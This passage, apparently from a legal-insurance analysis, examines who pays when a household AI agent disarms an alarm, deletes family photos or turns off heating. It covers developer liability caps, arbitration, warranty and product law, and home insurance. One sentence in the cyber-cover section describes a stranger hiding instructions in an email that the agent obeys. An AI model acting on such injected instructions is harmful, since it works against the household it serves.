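| Amazon (Alexa), 14 May 2026 | $50 | Individual arbitration or small claims court | $50 |
| OpenClaw, MIT License, undated | No liability at all | No clause | $0 |

Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after customers filed around 75,000 individual claims, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Reinstates Binding Arbitration, Bars Class-Action Lawsuits* (2026). A company normally pays fees for each arbitration, so many small claims can cost more than a class action. Amazon restored the clause on 14 August 2026, with procedures designed to handle mass filings, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026). The Alexa terms adopt Amazon's general rules on disputes, so the clause also covers Alexa.

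OpenAI has a similar defence against mass filings. If the same lawyers file 25 or more similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration provider groups them into batches of up to 50, with one arbitrator and one set of fees for each batch. Customers can opt out of arbitration by filling in a form within 30 days of opening an account. Very few people are likely to do that when they install a household assistant.

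American courts generally enforce arbitration clauses under the Federal Arbitration Act, and in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) the US Supreme Court held that California could not refuse to enforce class action waivers in consumer contracts that require arbitration. Suppose a faulty update deletes photos in 10,000 homes and each family pays a recovery firm $2,500. A class action would put $25 million at stake. If the families must claim separately and only 1% do, the developer faces claims of $250,000, which a liability cap of $240 per family would reduce to $24,000.

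### What American warranty law allows

The main American law on warranties is Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on the sale of goods that nearly every state has adopted. Under Article 2, a merchant's sale of goods carries an implied warranty of merchantability, a promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. An agent that disarms a burglar alarm when asked to mute notifications probably fails that test.

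Section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets the seller disclaim the implied warranty of merchantability. A written disclaimer has to be conspicuous, which is why suppliers put it in capital letters. It also has to mention merchantability, but the words "as is" are usually enough by themselves. Massachusetts and a few other states forbid such disclaimers in consumer sales.

Section 2-719(3) is stricter about exclusions of damages. It allows a seller to exclude consequential damages (losses that follow from the product's failure) unless the exclusion is unconscionable (grossly unfair). If consumer goods injure someone, courts presume that the exclusion is unconscionable. In the smoke alarm variant, a burned family member would benefit from this presumption. The families in ALARM and PHOTOS lost only property, so they would have to prove that the exclusion is unconscionable. A court might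 well agree that they had no chance to negotiate the contract and still find the price low enough to justify the cap.

The Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, a 1975 federal law, adds some protection for buyers of equipment. A company that gives a written warranty on a consumer product cannot disclaim the implied warranties, although it can limit how long they last if it calls its own warranty "limited". The Act does not require anyone to give a written warranty, and it doesn't stop a company that gives a limited one from excluding consequential damages. The owner of a smart thermostat might therefore keep the right to a working thermostat but not to compensation for a pipe that bursts because the thermostat failed.

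It is doubtful whether either law covers a household agent. Article 2 applies to goods, and Magnuson-Moss defines a consumer product as "tangible personal property". Courts have often applied Article 2 to software that came on a disk, but a cloud subscription looks more like a service. Under the 2022 amendments to the Code, the treatment of a mixed sale, such as a speaker that comes with an agent, depends partly on which element predominates. If Article 2 does not apply, the family loses the implied warranty and the limits on disclaiming it. Courts can still reject unconscionable terms under ordinary contract law, but without Article 2's presumption about injuries.

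A product liability claim is harder to disclaim because it doesn't depend on a promise. Under section 18 of the third Restatement, disclaimers and caps do not reduce a valid claim for harm to a person caused by a new product. The section does not protect property damage claims in the same way, so whether a cap limits a product claim in ALARM may depend on the state. The AI LEAD Act would restrict such clauses in contracts for AI systems if Congress passed it.

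### People who never accepted the terms

The terms do not bind the neighbour in HEATING or the guest in the smoke alarm variant, so both can sue the developer in court, in tort, for their full losses. The most common version of section 2-318 of the Code also extends a seller's warranty to injured guests in the buyer's home. However, any valid disclaimer of that warranty also applies to the guest, who would usually do better with a negligence or product claim.

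The cap is less certain to apply to other members of the household. The computer in the Davidov case belonged to his wife. If a spouse had never accepted the supplier's terms, the cap might not limit a claim for the spouse's own photos. Amazon tries to prevent this by having customers accept the Alexa terms for "all other persons who use Alexa under your account". A since-replaced version of Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) was broader and included "all members of your household". But one adult cannot usually give up another's rights without permission, so Amazon's better argument would be that the spouse accepted the terms by using Alexa.

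A developer can also recover what it pays from its customer through an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. American consumers who use Claude promise to indemnify Anthropic against claims that arise from their use of Claude or from Claude's actions. OpenAI and Google ask this only of businesses.

Suppose a jury in HEATING makes the developer pay the neighbour $5,600 and the family pay $2,400. With an indemnity like Anthropic's, the developer could demand its $5,600 back from the family, which would then bear the whole $8,000. California courts read indemnities narrowly when a company uses them to pass on the cost of its own negligence, and a judge might well find this one unconscionable when enforced against a household. The family would still have to hire a lawyer to contest the demand.

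### Alarm contracts and gross negligence

In the closest precedent, a human made almost the same mistake as the agent in ALARM. The owner of a Manhattan skyscraper paid Holmes Protection to monitor its fire alarm and call the fire department. A building employee called Holmes about the system's status, and the dispatcher wrongly took the call to mean that Holmes should disregard the building's signals. The dispatcher then ignored real fire signals, and the fire spread. When the owner sued, Holmes pointed to a contract that excluded its liability and, failing that, limited it to a small sum.

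New York's highest court decided the case, *Sommer v. Federal Signal*, in 1992. Judge Judith Kaye wrote that a company cannot use a contract to protect itself from its own gross negligence, which in New York means reckless disregard for the rights of others or conduct that "smacks" of intentional wrongdoing. The court applied this rule to the small cap as well as the full exclusion, so a company can't avoid it by offering a token sum. It held that a jury could find Holmes grossly negligent and left the question for trial. If the dispatcher was only careless, the clauses would protect Holmes.

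The court also let the owner sue in tort despite the contract between the two sides. Kaye reasoned that fire monitoring affects the public interest and that a failure can be catastrophic. This part of the decision would help a family if the agent's developer argued that its duties came only from the contract, as the IT contractor in Mentis Sciences successfully did.

*Sommer* is something of an exception, because alarm companies usually win these cases. A year later, in *Colnaghi v. Jewelers Protection Services*, thieves entered an art gallery through a skylight that the alarm company had not wired. The same court held that this was not gross negligence and enforced the exclusion. In *Better Food Markets v. American District Telegraph* (1953), the California Supreme Court upheld a $50 limit after a burglary that cost a shop about $36,000. Courts can enforce a limit even when a customer dies.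 In *Spengler v. ADT* (2007), the company gave the emergency services the wrong address for a customer, who died, and a federal appeals court applying Michigan law limited the claim to $500. It reasoned that the company's duty came only from the contract, whereas Judge Kaye had found a separate duty in *Sommer*.

The usual justification for these decisions is that an alarm company charges for a service, not for the value of what is inside the building. The company rarely knows what the contents are worth, while the owner knows and can buy insurance. This reasoning applies fairly well to an agent that operates a burglar alarm, but less well to PHOTOS, because the developer's software can detect that it is about to delete 15,000 pictures.

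An agent's developer has another advantage over Holmes, because traditional vicarious liability does not extend to software. The law attributed the dispatcher's conduct to Holmes, but the family would need evidence that people at the developer had been reckless. In *Abacus Federal Savings Bank v. ADT* (2012), New York's highest court accepted that a bank had alleged gross negligence by claiming that its alarm companies had known of malfunctions for weeks or months and done nothing. A developer that ignored reports of wrongly disarmed alarms would be open to a similar claim, but one that first encountered the problem in ALARM probably would not. It seems perverse that a company could strengthen its exclusion clause by replacing a careless dispatcher with software that makes the same mistakes.

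California law, which governs the American terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, may favor the family more. The California Supreme Court held in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) that a release generally can't cover future gross negligence. It defined gross negligence as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from what a reasonable person would do, neither of which requires anything close to intent. Ring already requires a passcode before Alexa can disarm its alarm, so a family could argue that letting an agent do so with no check is an extreme departure from normal practice. The argument is credible, but a judge could easily call the missing check ordinary negligence.

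### What European and British customers agree to

The same companies offer European consumers better terms. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI promises these customers "reasonable skill and care" and accepts responsibility for losses that it causes by breaching the terms or that were reasonably foreseeable. Customers can sue in their local courts under their local law. The $100 cap appears only in an addendum for business users.

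Google likewise does not cap its liability to consumers in the European Economic Area. It caps its liability to business users there at €500 or 125% of a year's fees, whichever is greater. Google also acknowledges the legal guarantee that European consumers have if a digital service does not work as it should.

British customers of Anthropic and Amazon get less protection. The British version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) still makes users responsible for all actions, and caps Anthropic's liability at £100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater. The cap doesn't apply to death or injury caused by Anthropic's negligence, or to any liability that it would be unlawful to limit. Anthropic also accepts responsibility for the foreseeable results of its negligence, which is hard to reconcile with the cap. The British version of Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2025) caps liability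 at £50, but doesn't limit statutory rights or liability for death, injury or fraud.

### Limits on these clauses in European law

Article 15 of the new product liability directive prevents both contracts and national laws from limiting or excluding a manufacturer's liability to an injured person under the directive. The 1985 directive already prohibited such contract terms, but it was unclear whether it applied to software. If the agent in PHOTOS is defective and the new directive covers it, the developer owes the full $2,500, whatever terms the family accepted.

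Article 15 protects only claims under the directive. For other claims, such as a contract claim for the stolen goods in ALARM, the family would rely on the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993. A standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the two sides. The 1993 directive lists terms that may be unfair, including limits on liability for death or injury, inappropriate limits on a consumer's rights when a supplier performs badly, and some clauses that force consumers into arbitration. A court that finds a cap unfair must normally disregard it entirely and can't replace €50 with a more reasonable figure, so a company that sets a very low cap risks losing the cap altogether.

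The Digital Content Directive of 2019 requires an agent to match the contract's description and meet consumers' reasonable expectations, even if the customer provides personal data instead of paying. If the agent falls short, the supplier has to fix it, and if that fails, the customer can get a price reduction or end the contract. For a continuing service, the supplier has to prove that the agent met the standard at the relevant time. Suppliers can't avoid these duties with a general warning that actions may go wrong, because a customer must expressly and separately accept any specific shortcoming. However, the directive leaves compensation for further losses to national law, so by itself it might get the family in PHOTOS a subscription refund but not the recovery firm's fee.

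Section 46 of Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 fits PHOTOS well. It applies when digital content supplied by a business damages a consumer's device or other digital content. If reasonable care and skill would have prevented the damage, the consumer can require the business to repair it or pay compensation. This holds even if the digital content was free, provided there was a contract. The family therefore does not need to show that photos are property, which was its main difficulty under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The developer's best reply is that a cloud agent is a service and not digital content, but the family would answer that the app on its laptop is digital content.

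A business can limit its section 46 liability only if the limit is fair under section 62, the British version of the European unfairness test. A £50 or £100 cap on a loss the business carelessly caused would probably fail that test. Section 46 does not cover the broken door in ALARM, because a door is neither a device nor digital content. If the agent counts as a product, the family could rely on the 1987 Act for the door, and the producer could not exclude that liability by contract. Otherwise the family would need a claim in contract or negligence, and the cap would again have to be fair.

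### What the families in ALARM and PHOTOS would recover

The table is based on three assumptions: the developer was at fault or its agent was defective, the family bears 20% of the fault in ALARM, and the award in PHOTOS is not reduced for the missing backup.

| Legal position | ALARM, loss of $14,000 | PHOTOS, recovery fee of $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, court enforces the terms | $0 to $240 | $0 to $240 |
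| United States, developer was grossly negligent | $11,200 | $2,500, if the court compensates lost data |
| European Union, new directive | $11,200, or $1,600 if stolen goods do not count | $2,500 |
| United Kingdom | $11,200 if the agent is a product or the cap is unfair | $2,500 if section 46 applies and the cap is unfair |

The American families could get nothing even for losses below the cap. Under OpenAI's terms, the developer in PHOTOS would argue that the exclusion for lost data bars the claim. In ALARM, it would argue that the burglary is a consequential loss and therefore also excluded. Google's exclusion of "indirect or consequential losses" raises the same question.

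If a European court ruled that the directive did not cover the stolen goods, a customer of OpenAI or Google would at least face no cap on a separate claim for the remaining $9,600.

In California, a small claims court can hear an individual's claim for up to $12,500, which is enough for either family. OpenAI and Amazon both allow small claims suits, and a family doesn't need a lawyer to bring one. The judge would still have to decide whether the cap is valid, and a family without a lawyer is unlikely to bring up *City of Santa Barbara*. Some companies may refund a few hundred dollars to avoid sending anyone to the hearing.

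### Whether caps are worth having

One argument for liability caps is that they keep prices down. Without them, a developer that charges $240 a year would have to collect enough from all its customers to pay for the accidents of a few. Families with little to lose would then subsidise families with expensive belongings. Many households already have home insurance, so paying for the same protection again may be wasteful. Anthropic tells American customers that "we would not offer the services to you" without its limits.

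How much a cap saves customers depends on how often agents cause harm. If one home in 10,000 had a heating accident each year, full compensation of $38,000 would cost $3.80 per customer, or less than 2% of the subscription, before legal costs. Most people would probably accept that. Compensation would use up the whole subscription if one home in 158 had an accident each year, but an agent that caused accidents that often would be too dangerous to sell without a minimum temperature, whether or not liability was capped.

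Losses that hit many households at once are a more serious problem. In January 2016, a software update drained the batteries of Nest thermostats and left some owners without heating. Nest, which Google had bought two years earlier, said it had fixed the problem for nearly all its customers. Nick Bilton, a *New York Times* columnist whose own thermostat had failed, pointed out that pipes could burst in empty houses. Nest's terms required customers to arbitrate disputes individually and barred class actions. Google's general terms, which now list Nest devices, cap liability but have no arbitration clause, though product-specific terms can take precedence.

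If a similar fault in an agent's update froze pipes in 10,000 homes, and each home had the losses in HEATING, the total would be $380 million. A small developer would go bankrupt, and an insurer may not want to cover a risk that can hit thousands of policyholders at once. This is a good reason to limit a developer's total liability for a single fault, but it does not justify limiting one family to $50.

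Caps would also be easier to defend if customers knowingly accepted them in return for a lower price. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of about 48,000 households on the sites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those spent too little time on it to read much. A developer that offered a higher cap for a slightly higher price would gain almost no customers, because hardly anyone would notice. Journalists and consumer groups could read the terms for everyone else, but few people would choose a voice assistant based on its liability terms.

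OpenAI and Google already sell to European consumers without a liability cap, which suggests that the business does not depend on caps of a few hundred dollars. This is weak evidence, since both companies are large and Europeans may sue less often. As a compromise for the largest risks, the 1985 directive let countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, at no less than 70 million European currency units. Germany set its cap at €85 million. The new directive no longer allows such caps.

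## What a home insurance policy would pay

An American family that can collect at most $240 from the developer will probably turn to its home insurer next. The insurer only has to decide whether the policy covers what happened, not whether the agent was defective. It would probably pay about $13,000 in ALARM and nothing in PHOTOS.

### How to read a home policy

The usual model for American home insurance policies is the Insurance Services Office's *Homeowners 3* (2021), or HO-3, a standard form that insurers can use as written or change. InsuranceXDate, a website for insurance agents, lists this edition as current in 41 jurisdictions. Ten others, including California, Florida and Texas, still use the previous edition, *Homeowners 3* (2010), which has lower limits but nearly the same clauses on theft, freezing and liability.

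To work out what a policy pays, an insurer's claims adjuster looks at five things:

- The insured cause, or peril, is the kind of event the policy pays for, such as theft.
- An exclusion takes some losses back out of the cover.
- A condition is something the policyholder has to do, such as reporting a theft to the police.
- A limit is the most the insurer pays, either in total or for one type of property.
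- The deductible, $1,000 in all three cases, comes off the payment.

HO-3 covers the building against any "direct physical loss" it doesn't exclude, but covers the contents only against 16 named causes. The policyholder normally has to show that the loss falls within the cover, and the insurer then has to prove any exclusion it relies on. If a clause is truly ambiguous, American and British courts tend to choose the reading that favours the policyholder. That helps families with household agents, because nobody wrote these clauses with such software in mind.

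HO-3 is for people who own and live in a building of one to four homes. A family that owns a single flat, as in HEATING, would more often have HO-6, a related form with similar wording on freezing and liability. British insurers each write their own policies, which have the same basic parts, but some impose more specific duties about alarms and heating.

### A burglary with the alarm off

HO-3 covers theft without requiring a working alarm, a forced entry or a locked door. It excludes theft by an "insured", but that term means the policyholder and certain other household members, not their software. The family in ALARM can therefore start its claim from the full $14,000 loss, less the $1,000 deductible.

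Limits on certain kinds of property may reduce this payment. HO-3 pays no more than $2,000 for stolen jewellery, $3,000 for silverware and $300 for cash. If $5,000 of the stolen goods were jewellery, the payment would fall from $13,000 to $10,000. The standard form also pays only what the goods were worth when they were stolen, so a family that replaces an old television with a new one pays the difference.

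The insurer's best argument concerns the alarm discount. Many insurers charge less for a home with an approved alarm, using endorsement HO 04 16 (an endorsement is an add-on that changes the standard form). PropertyCasualty360's *Standard Homeowners Endorsements Discussed Part 1* (2024) explains that the insurer multiplies the base premium by a factor between 0.87 and 1.00, so the discount is at most 13%. In return, the family must keep the system working and promptly report any change to it.

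The insurer could argue that an alarm isn't in working order if a remark about notifications can switch it off. The family would reply that the alarm worked properly, because it disarmed on command, as it does whenever somebody comes home. "Working order" describes the condition of the equipment, not whether it is on at the time.

The family's reading is much stronger, partly because insurers can write stricter requirements when they want them. IRMI, an insurance reference publisher, quotes a commercial property endorsement that makes businesses keep certain automatic systems "in the 'on' position at all times", and the home endorsement has no equivalent requirement.

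The duty to report changes is harder to apply. An insurer could plausibly argue that letting an AI agent disarm the alarm is a change to the system, and hardly any family would think to report it. The family could just as plausibly answer that the clause is about replacing or removing equipment.

Even if the family broke its promise, it may not lose the claim. Under HO-3, the insurer need not pay if a policyholder neglects its duties after a loss and that failure harms the insurer's position. PropertyCasualty360 mentions no such penalty for neglecting the alarm. The insurer could still rely on a general clause that bars lawsuits by anyone who has not fully complied with the property terms. But a judge might well think it excessive for the family to forfeit $13,000 over a discount worth at most $260 on a base premium of $2,000.

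State law sometimes limits the insurer further. In New York, an insurer can refuse a claim for breach of a warranty (a promise that the insurance depends on) only if the breach materially increased the risk of that kind of loss. This would not help the family much in ALARM, since switching off a burglar alarm clearly makes burglary more likely. Oddly, although the discount is meant to reward caution, a family that never asked for it made no promise and so could not lose its claim this way.

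In Britain, a policy may go further and require the family to set the alarm whenever the home is empty. If the family doesn't comply, it can still recover under section 11 of the Insurance Act 2015 by showing that its breach "could not have increased the risk of the loss which actually occurred". The insurer therefore can't refuse to pay for a burst pipe because the alarm was off. A consumer's policy can't remove this protection.

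Section 11 gives the family in ALARM little help, because an unset alarm increases the risk of a burglary. It might help if the thieves had entered a garage that the alarm never covered. The family's better argument is that it did not break the term. If the policy required the family to set the alarm before leaving, and it did, the agent's later command is not obviously a breach by the family. A breach would be harder to deny if the term required the alarm to stay on throughout the absence.

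### A frozen pipe and reasonable care

In HEATING, the insurer pays either $29,000 or nothing, depending on one clause. HO-3 covers damage from frozen plumbing only if the policyholder used "reasonable care" to keep the building heated, or to shut off the water and drain the pipes. If the building has an automatic sprinkler system, as many blocks of flats do, the policyholder must use the same care to keep both the water and the heating on.

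The clause only requires the household to take care, so a family whose boiler fails during a cold spell can still claim if it had looked after the boiler. Nearly everyone lets a thermostat run the heating unsupervised, so using a machine cannot be careless in itself.

The policyholder's best argument is that the family entrusted the heating to a product sold for that job, much as they might have asked a house-sitter to look after it. If the house-sitter turned the heating off by mistake, most people would blame the house-sitter. Under HO-3, the question is whether "you" used reasonable care, and "you" means the named policyholder and a spouse who lives there, so the agent's carelessness isn't automatically the family's.

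The insurer would object that the family never told the agent to protect the pipes. The family asked for a lower bill in January, while the home was empty, which gave the agent a reason to turn down the heat. The family could have included a minimum temperature in that instruction or checked the thermostat from a phone while away.

I expect an adjuster or a judge to care most about whether the family set a minimum temperature, whether the agent had already managed the heating safely in freezing weather, and whether anyone ignored a low-temperature alert. A family that had told the agent "keep it above 12 degrees and save what you can" should win.

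 In HEATING as it stands, with no mention of frost and no sign that anyone checked, the insurer has a slightly better case.

The freezing clause is also all or nothing. If a jury put 30% of the fault on the family, the family could still claim $21,000 from the developer under comparative fault, before any cap. Under the clause, the same carelessness could cost the family the whole $29,000, because the insurer doesn't have to compare the family's fault with anyone else's.

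The insurer might try two other exclusions that apply to the building. One excludes loss caused by the "acts or decisions" of any person or organisation, and the other excludes loss caused by faulty design. An agent turning off the heating could fall under either. But both have an exception for "ensuing loss", meaning later damage that nothing else in the policy excludes. If the family satisfies the freezing clause, the flood should count as ensuing loss. Courts are also reluctant to read the first exclusion literally, because it would then exclude almost any loss that began with a human choice.

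British policies vary more. Many stop covering burst pipes once a home has been empty for 30 or 60 days in a row, and some also require a minimum temperature during winter absences. A fixed minimum is worse for a family with an agent than a duty of care, because the family breaks the term if the temperature drops below it, however sensible its arrangements were. Section 11 of the Insurance Act 2015 would not help the family, because it applies only when the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss, and a cold house makes frozen pipes more likely.

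The British family is better off than the American one if the policy contains only a general duty to take reasonable care. In *Sofi v. Prudential Assurance* (1993), thieves took jewellery that a traveller had left in a car's locked glove compartment during a short stop at Dover. The Court of Appeal held that policyholders breach such a duty only if they are reckless, meaning that they recognised a danger and didn't care whether they averted it. A family that forgot about frost was not reckless, so it did not breach the duty.

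### Deleted photos and home cyber cover

HO-3 covers contents only against 16 listed causes, and accidental deletion is not one of them. The family's claim in PHOTOS therefore fails before any exclusion or limit matters. The closest listed cause is vandalism or malicious mischief, which doesn't apply because it requires malice and the agent was trying to tidy up.

A more expensive form, HO-5, covers contents against any direct physical loss that it doesn't exclude. The family wouldn't have to tie the loss to a cause listed in the policy, but they would still have to show that deletion is a physical loss. In lawsuits over businesses closed during the Covid-19 pandemic, most American courts read similar wording to require some tangible change to property. The Massachusetts ruling on a design company's deleted data would help the family a little, though it concerned negligence, not insurance.

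HO-3 does pay something for lost information if an insured cause destroys it. Suppose a fire ruins the laptop and a recovery firm charges the same $2,500. The policy pays up to $2,000 for "personal records" in any medium, including the cost of restoring the information. After the deductible, the family would receive $1,000 toward the recovery bill. The family could argue that holiday pictures aren't "records", so the low limit doesn't apply, but that could backfire because the clause on records is the best evidence that the policy covers stored information at all. The older edition limits payment for personal records to $1,500, and both editions exclude business data.

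Some insurers sell a cyber add-on for home policies. Western National's *Optional Coverage Endorsements* lists one with a total limit of $10,000 for the family's own losses, including data recovery and system restoration. That limit would easily cover the invoice in PHOTOS if the add-on applied to an agent's mistake.

Home cyber insurance usually won't pay to recover files that a family's own AI agent deletes. These policies commonly cover data recovery after a "computer attack", which they define as malware or access by someone without permission. Western National's other cyber coverages, such as cyber crime, extortion and bullying, also involve a wrongdoer. If its data recovery cover uses the usual definition, it wouldn't pay for a folder deleted by an agent the family had authorized.

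The policyholder's best argument is that the agent had permission to tidy the laptop but not to destroy the photos, so deleting them was an unauthorised use of the computer. The insurer would reply that the family installed the agent and gave it access to the folder. It could cite *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. That case interpreted a criminal statute, but its distinction between entering a forbidden area and misusing a permitted one fits PHOTOS closely, so the insurer would probably win.

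The answer changes if a stranger causes the deletion by hiding instructions in an email that the agent reads. The stranger had no permission to use the laptop, even indirectly, so this looks much more like the attack that the add-on describes. Two families could therefore lose identical folders to identical commands, and the add-on would cover only the family that was attacked.

### Whether a badly performed instruction is an accident

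The liability cover in an HO-3 policy pays other people the damages that the family legally owes them for injury or property damage caused by an "occurrence". The policy defines an occurrence as "an accident", including repeated exposure to the same harmful conditions, but doesn't define "accident".

The insurer could argue that nothing in HEATING was accidental until the frost arrived. The family chose to give the instruction, and the agent turned the heating off on purpose. Some California decisions support this view. In *Fire Insurance Exchange v. Superior Court* (2010), homeowners built partly on a neighbour's land, mistakenly believing they were entitled to. The court held that this was not an accident because they had meant to build where they did.

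The family would point to *State Farm v. Superior Court* (2008), in which a California appeal court treated an injury as an accident. A man meant to throw another man into a swimming pool but misjudged the distance, and the victim broke his collarbone on a step. HEATING seems closer to the pool case than to the building case. The family wanted a smaller bill and a dry home, and an unplanned event, the complete loss of heat, came between its instruction and the flood.

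*Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018) also supports coverage. The California Supreme Court held that an employer's careless hiring and supervision could be an accident from the employer's point of view, even though the employee had deliberately abused a child. By analogy, it shouldn't matter that the agent sent the "off" command on purpose, because the family at most gave a careless instruction, and liability insurance is meant to cover carelessness.

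HO-3 separately excludes harm that an insured "expected or intended", even if the harm turns out to be of a different kind or degree, or happens to someone else. But the family in HEATING expected no damage of any kind, and the agent's expectations, if it can have any, don't count because it is not an insured. The insurer would have a stronger case for applying the exclusion if the family had dismissed a warning from the thermostat that the pipes were about to freeze.

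British law reaches a similar result. In *Burnett v. International Insurance Company of Hanover* (2021), a man died after door staff restrained him outside a bar in Aberdeen. The insurer relied on an exclusion for "deliberate acts". The UK Supreme Court held that this meant acts intended to cause injury, and that recklessness was not enough. Under similar wording, deliberately turning off the heating would not count as deliberately flooding a neighbour.

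### Paying the neighbour and the guest

The insurer pays the neighbour only what the family owes, so the neighbour still has to show that the family was careless. If the family had 30% of the fault, it would owe between $2,400 and the full $8,000, depending on the state's rule for dividing damages. The deductible doesn't apply, because HO-3 places it among the conditions for property claims. The insurer also has to provide a lawyer, even for a groundless suit. Since a trial could easily cost more than $8,000, the insurer may prefer to settle.

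Even if nobody can show carelessness, the neighbour may still get some money. An extra provision pays up to $5,000 ($1,000 in the older edition) for damage that an insured causes to other people's property, without requiring legal liability. The insurer might argue that the agent caused the damage, not an insured, while the family would argue that the damage resulted from their instruction to the agent.

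The freezing clause and the liability cover therefore pull in opposite directions:

| | The family took reasonable care | The family was careless |
|---|---|---|
| Family's own damage, $30,000 | $29,000 | $0 |
| Neighbour's damage, $8,000 | Up to $5,000 | $2,400 to $8,000 |

An insurer that refuses the family's own claim because the family was careless also strengthens the neighbour's claim. It will usually accept this, since paying the neighbour $8,000 is far less expensive than paying the family $29,000. One test concerns care to keep the building heated and the other concerns care toward the neighbour, but the same evidence would largely decide both.

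The home insurer might even have to pay the developer's share if the family agreed to an indemnity like Anthropic's. HO-3 generally excludes liability that a policyholder takes on by contract, except when the policyholder accepted someone else's liability in a written contract before the accident. If a court enforced such an indemnity in HEATING, the family could pass the developer's $5,600 demand to its insurer. The insurer would then have good reason to challenge the indemnity as unconscionable, and it could spend more on that challenge than the family could.

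If the household in the smoke alarm variant was careless, its liability cover pays the guest's damages up to the limit on the policy's front page, often between $100,000 and $500,000. Damages for serious burns can exceed that limit. If the household wasn't careless, HO-3 still pays the guest's necessary medical expenses for three years after the accident, up to a separate limit that is often only a few thousand dollars.

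HO-3 excludes injuries to insured household members from both kinds of payment, so a burned child who lives in the home gets nothing from the policy. If the child sues the developer and the developer asks the parents to pay part of the damages because they ignored an alert, the policy excludes that claim too.

### Whether home insurers mention AI

As of early December 2026, no home insurer appears to have published an AI exclusion or an extension that specifically covers household agents or robots. Neither edition of HO-3 mentions AI. PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots* reports that business insurers have begun to exclude AI from liability policies, but that doesn't show what home insurers do.

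The standard endorsement that sounds most relevant, HO 04 13, "Computer-Related Damage Or Injury Exclusion", was originally written for the millennium bug. It concerns computers that cannot process dates or times, and applies only to certain businesses run from home, such as day care. PropertyCasualty360 notes that the 2022 revision replaced the reference to the year 2000 with "one or more dates or times". The exclusion wouldn't apply to an agent that confuses two meanings of "notifications", because that error doesn't involve dates or times.

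In an article for CLM, an organisation for insurance claims professionals, the defence lawyer Ian Stewart calls this "silent AI" cover. Neither the insurer nor the policyholder has addressed whether the policy applies, so coverage depends on ordinary clauses about theft, frost and accidents. For now this mostly favours families, because an insurer that wants to refuse a claim has to find an exclusion in the existing text. That may change, since an insurer can decline to renew an HO-3 policy with 30 days' notice and can propose new wording once it has paid for enough accidents.

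### What changes when the agent has a body

Household robots are already on sale. CLM lists Unitree's R1 at $4,900 and NEO, a humanoid made by 1X Technologies, at $20,000 or $499 a month. A robot can cause the same losses as software, and it can also drop things, knock people over and leave the house.

HO-3 covers the building more broadly than its contents. If a robot puts its arm through a wall, the policy probably pays, because it covers the building against any physical loss that it doesn't exclude. It excludes damage by the family's own animals but has no similar exclusion for machines. If the robot drops a television, the policy pays nothing, because it covers contents only against 16 listed causes, and accidental dropping isn't one of them. "Falling objects" is on the list, but for contents it applies only when the object first damages the roof or an outside wall. For the same reason,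 the policy wouldn't pay to repair the robot itself after a fall downstairs.

A visitor injured by the robot may be able to claim under the liability cover, as Stewart suggests, but the insurer could invoke the motor vehicle exclusion. HO-3 defines a motor vehicle as any self-propelled land or amphibious vehicle. The insurer would argue that a walking robot propels itself, and the family would reply that a vehicle is something that carries people or goods and that nobody would call a humanoid one. The family's reading is more natural, though less so for a wheeled robot that carries shopping home.

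Even if a robot counts as a motor vehicle, HO-3 covers liability for it if it is used "solely to service a residence", doesn't legally have to be registered, and isn't used for business. A robot lawnmower fits that exception well. A humanoid that does the laundry but also walks the dog might not, because walking the dog may not count as servicing the residence. British policies often exclude motorised vehicles too, with exceptions for things like garden machinery and wheelchairs, but a humanoid is neither.

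HO-3 excludes liability for aircraft, including flying robots, unless they are model or hobby aircraft not used or designed to carry people or cargo. A drone that collects a parcel carries cargo, so the family would have no cover if the drone fell on a passer-by.

Some robots also have human operators. According to CLM, NEO works by itself about 60% to 70% of the time, and a person with a virtual reality headset helps with the rest. If that person knocks over a candle and starts a fire, the home insurer should pay for the damage as it would for any other fire. The insurer could then seek repayment from the operator's employer, under the rule that employers are liable for their employees' mistakes. That rule would not apply if the software had made the same mistake.

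## How an insurer can recover its payment from the developer

After paying $13,000 for the burglary in ALARM, the home insurer can use subrogation to try to recover the money from the developer. This is the main way a developer can end up paying for an insured loss, because the family has only its $1,000 deductible left to claim and hardly anyone would hire a lawyer for that.

### How subrogation works

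The insurer pays the family first, without waiting to find out who was at fault. It then takes over the family's claim against the developer, up to the amount it paid. As the home insurer Openly tells customers in *What is Subrogation?*, the family has to provide information and cooperate with the investigation. The insurer sends the developer a demand, and the two sides settle or go to court or arbitration.

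The insurer takes over the family's claim, which becomes neither stronger nor weaker, so if the family could recover only $240, so could the insurer. MWL's *California's Economic Loss Doctrine Clarified in Federal Decision* describes a case in which State Farm blamed a fire on an appliance that came with a house. The manufacturer, GE, argued that the economic loss rule should apply differently to insurers, and the court disagreed. The court also treated the appliance as a separate product from the house, which would help the insurer in HEATING if a builder had sold the home with the agent already installed.

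If the insurer recovers money, the family may get some or all of its deductible back. Citizens, Florida's non-profit insurer of last resort, recovered $4.9 million from manufacturers, contractors and others in 2014 and refunded nearly $310,000 to policyholders, according to Claims Journal (2015). Many American states let the family recover its whole loss before the insurer keeps anything, although the policy can sometimes change that order. Other states divide the money in proportion to what each side lost. Under English law, the insurer takes back its payment before the family recovers its deductible.

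When the family has large uninsured losses, the insurer and the family can disagree over how to split the money recovered. White and Williams describe a $1 million settlement with an electrical company, from which a judge gave about $722,000 to the insurer and $278,000 to the family.

### Insurers' record against product makers

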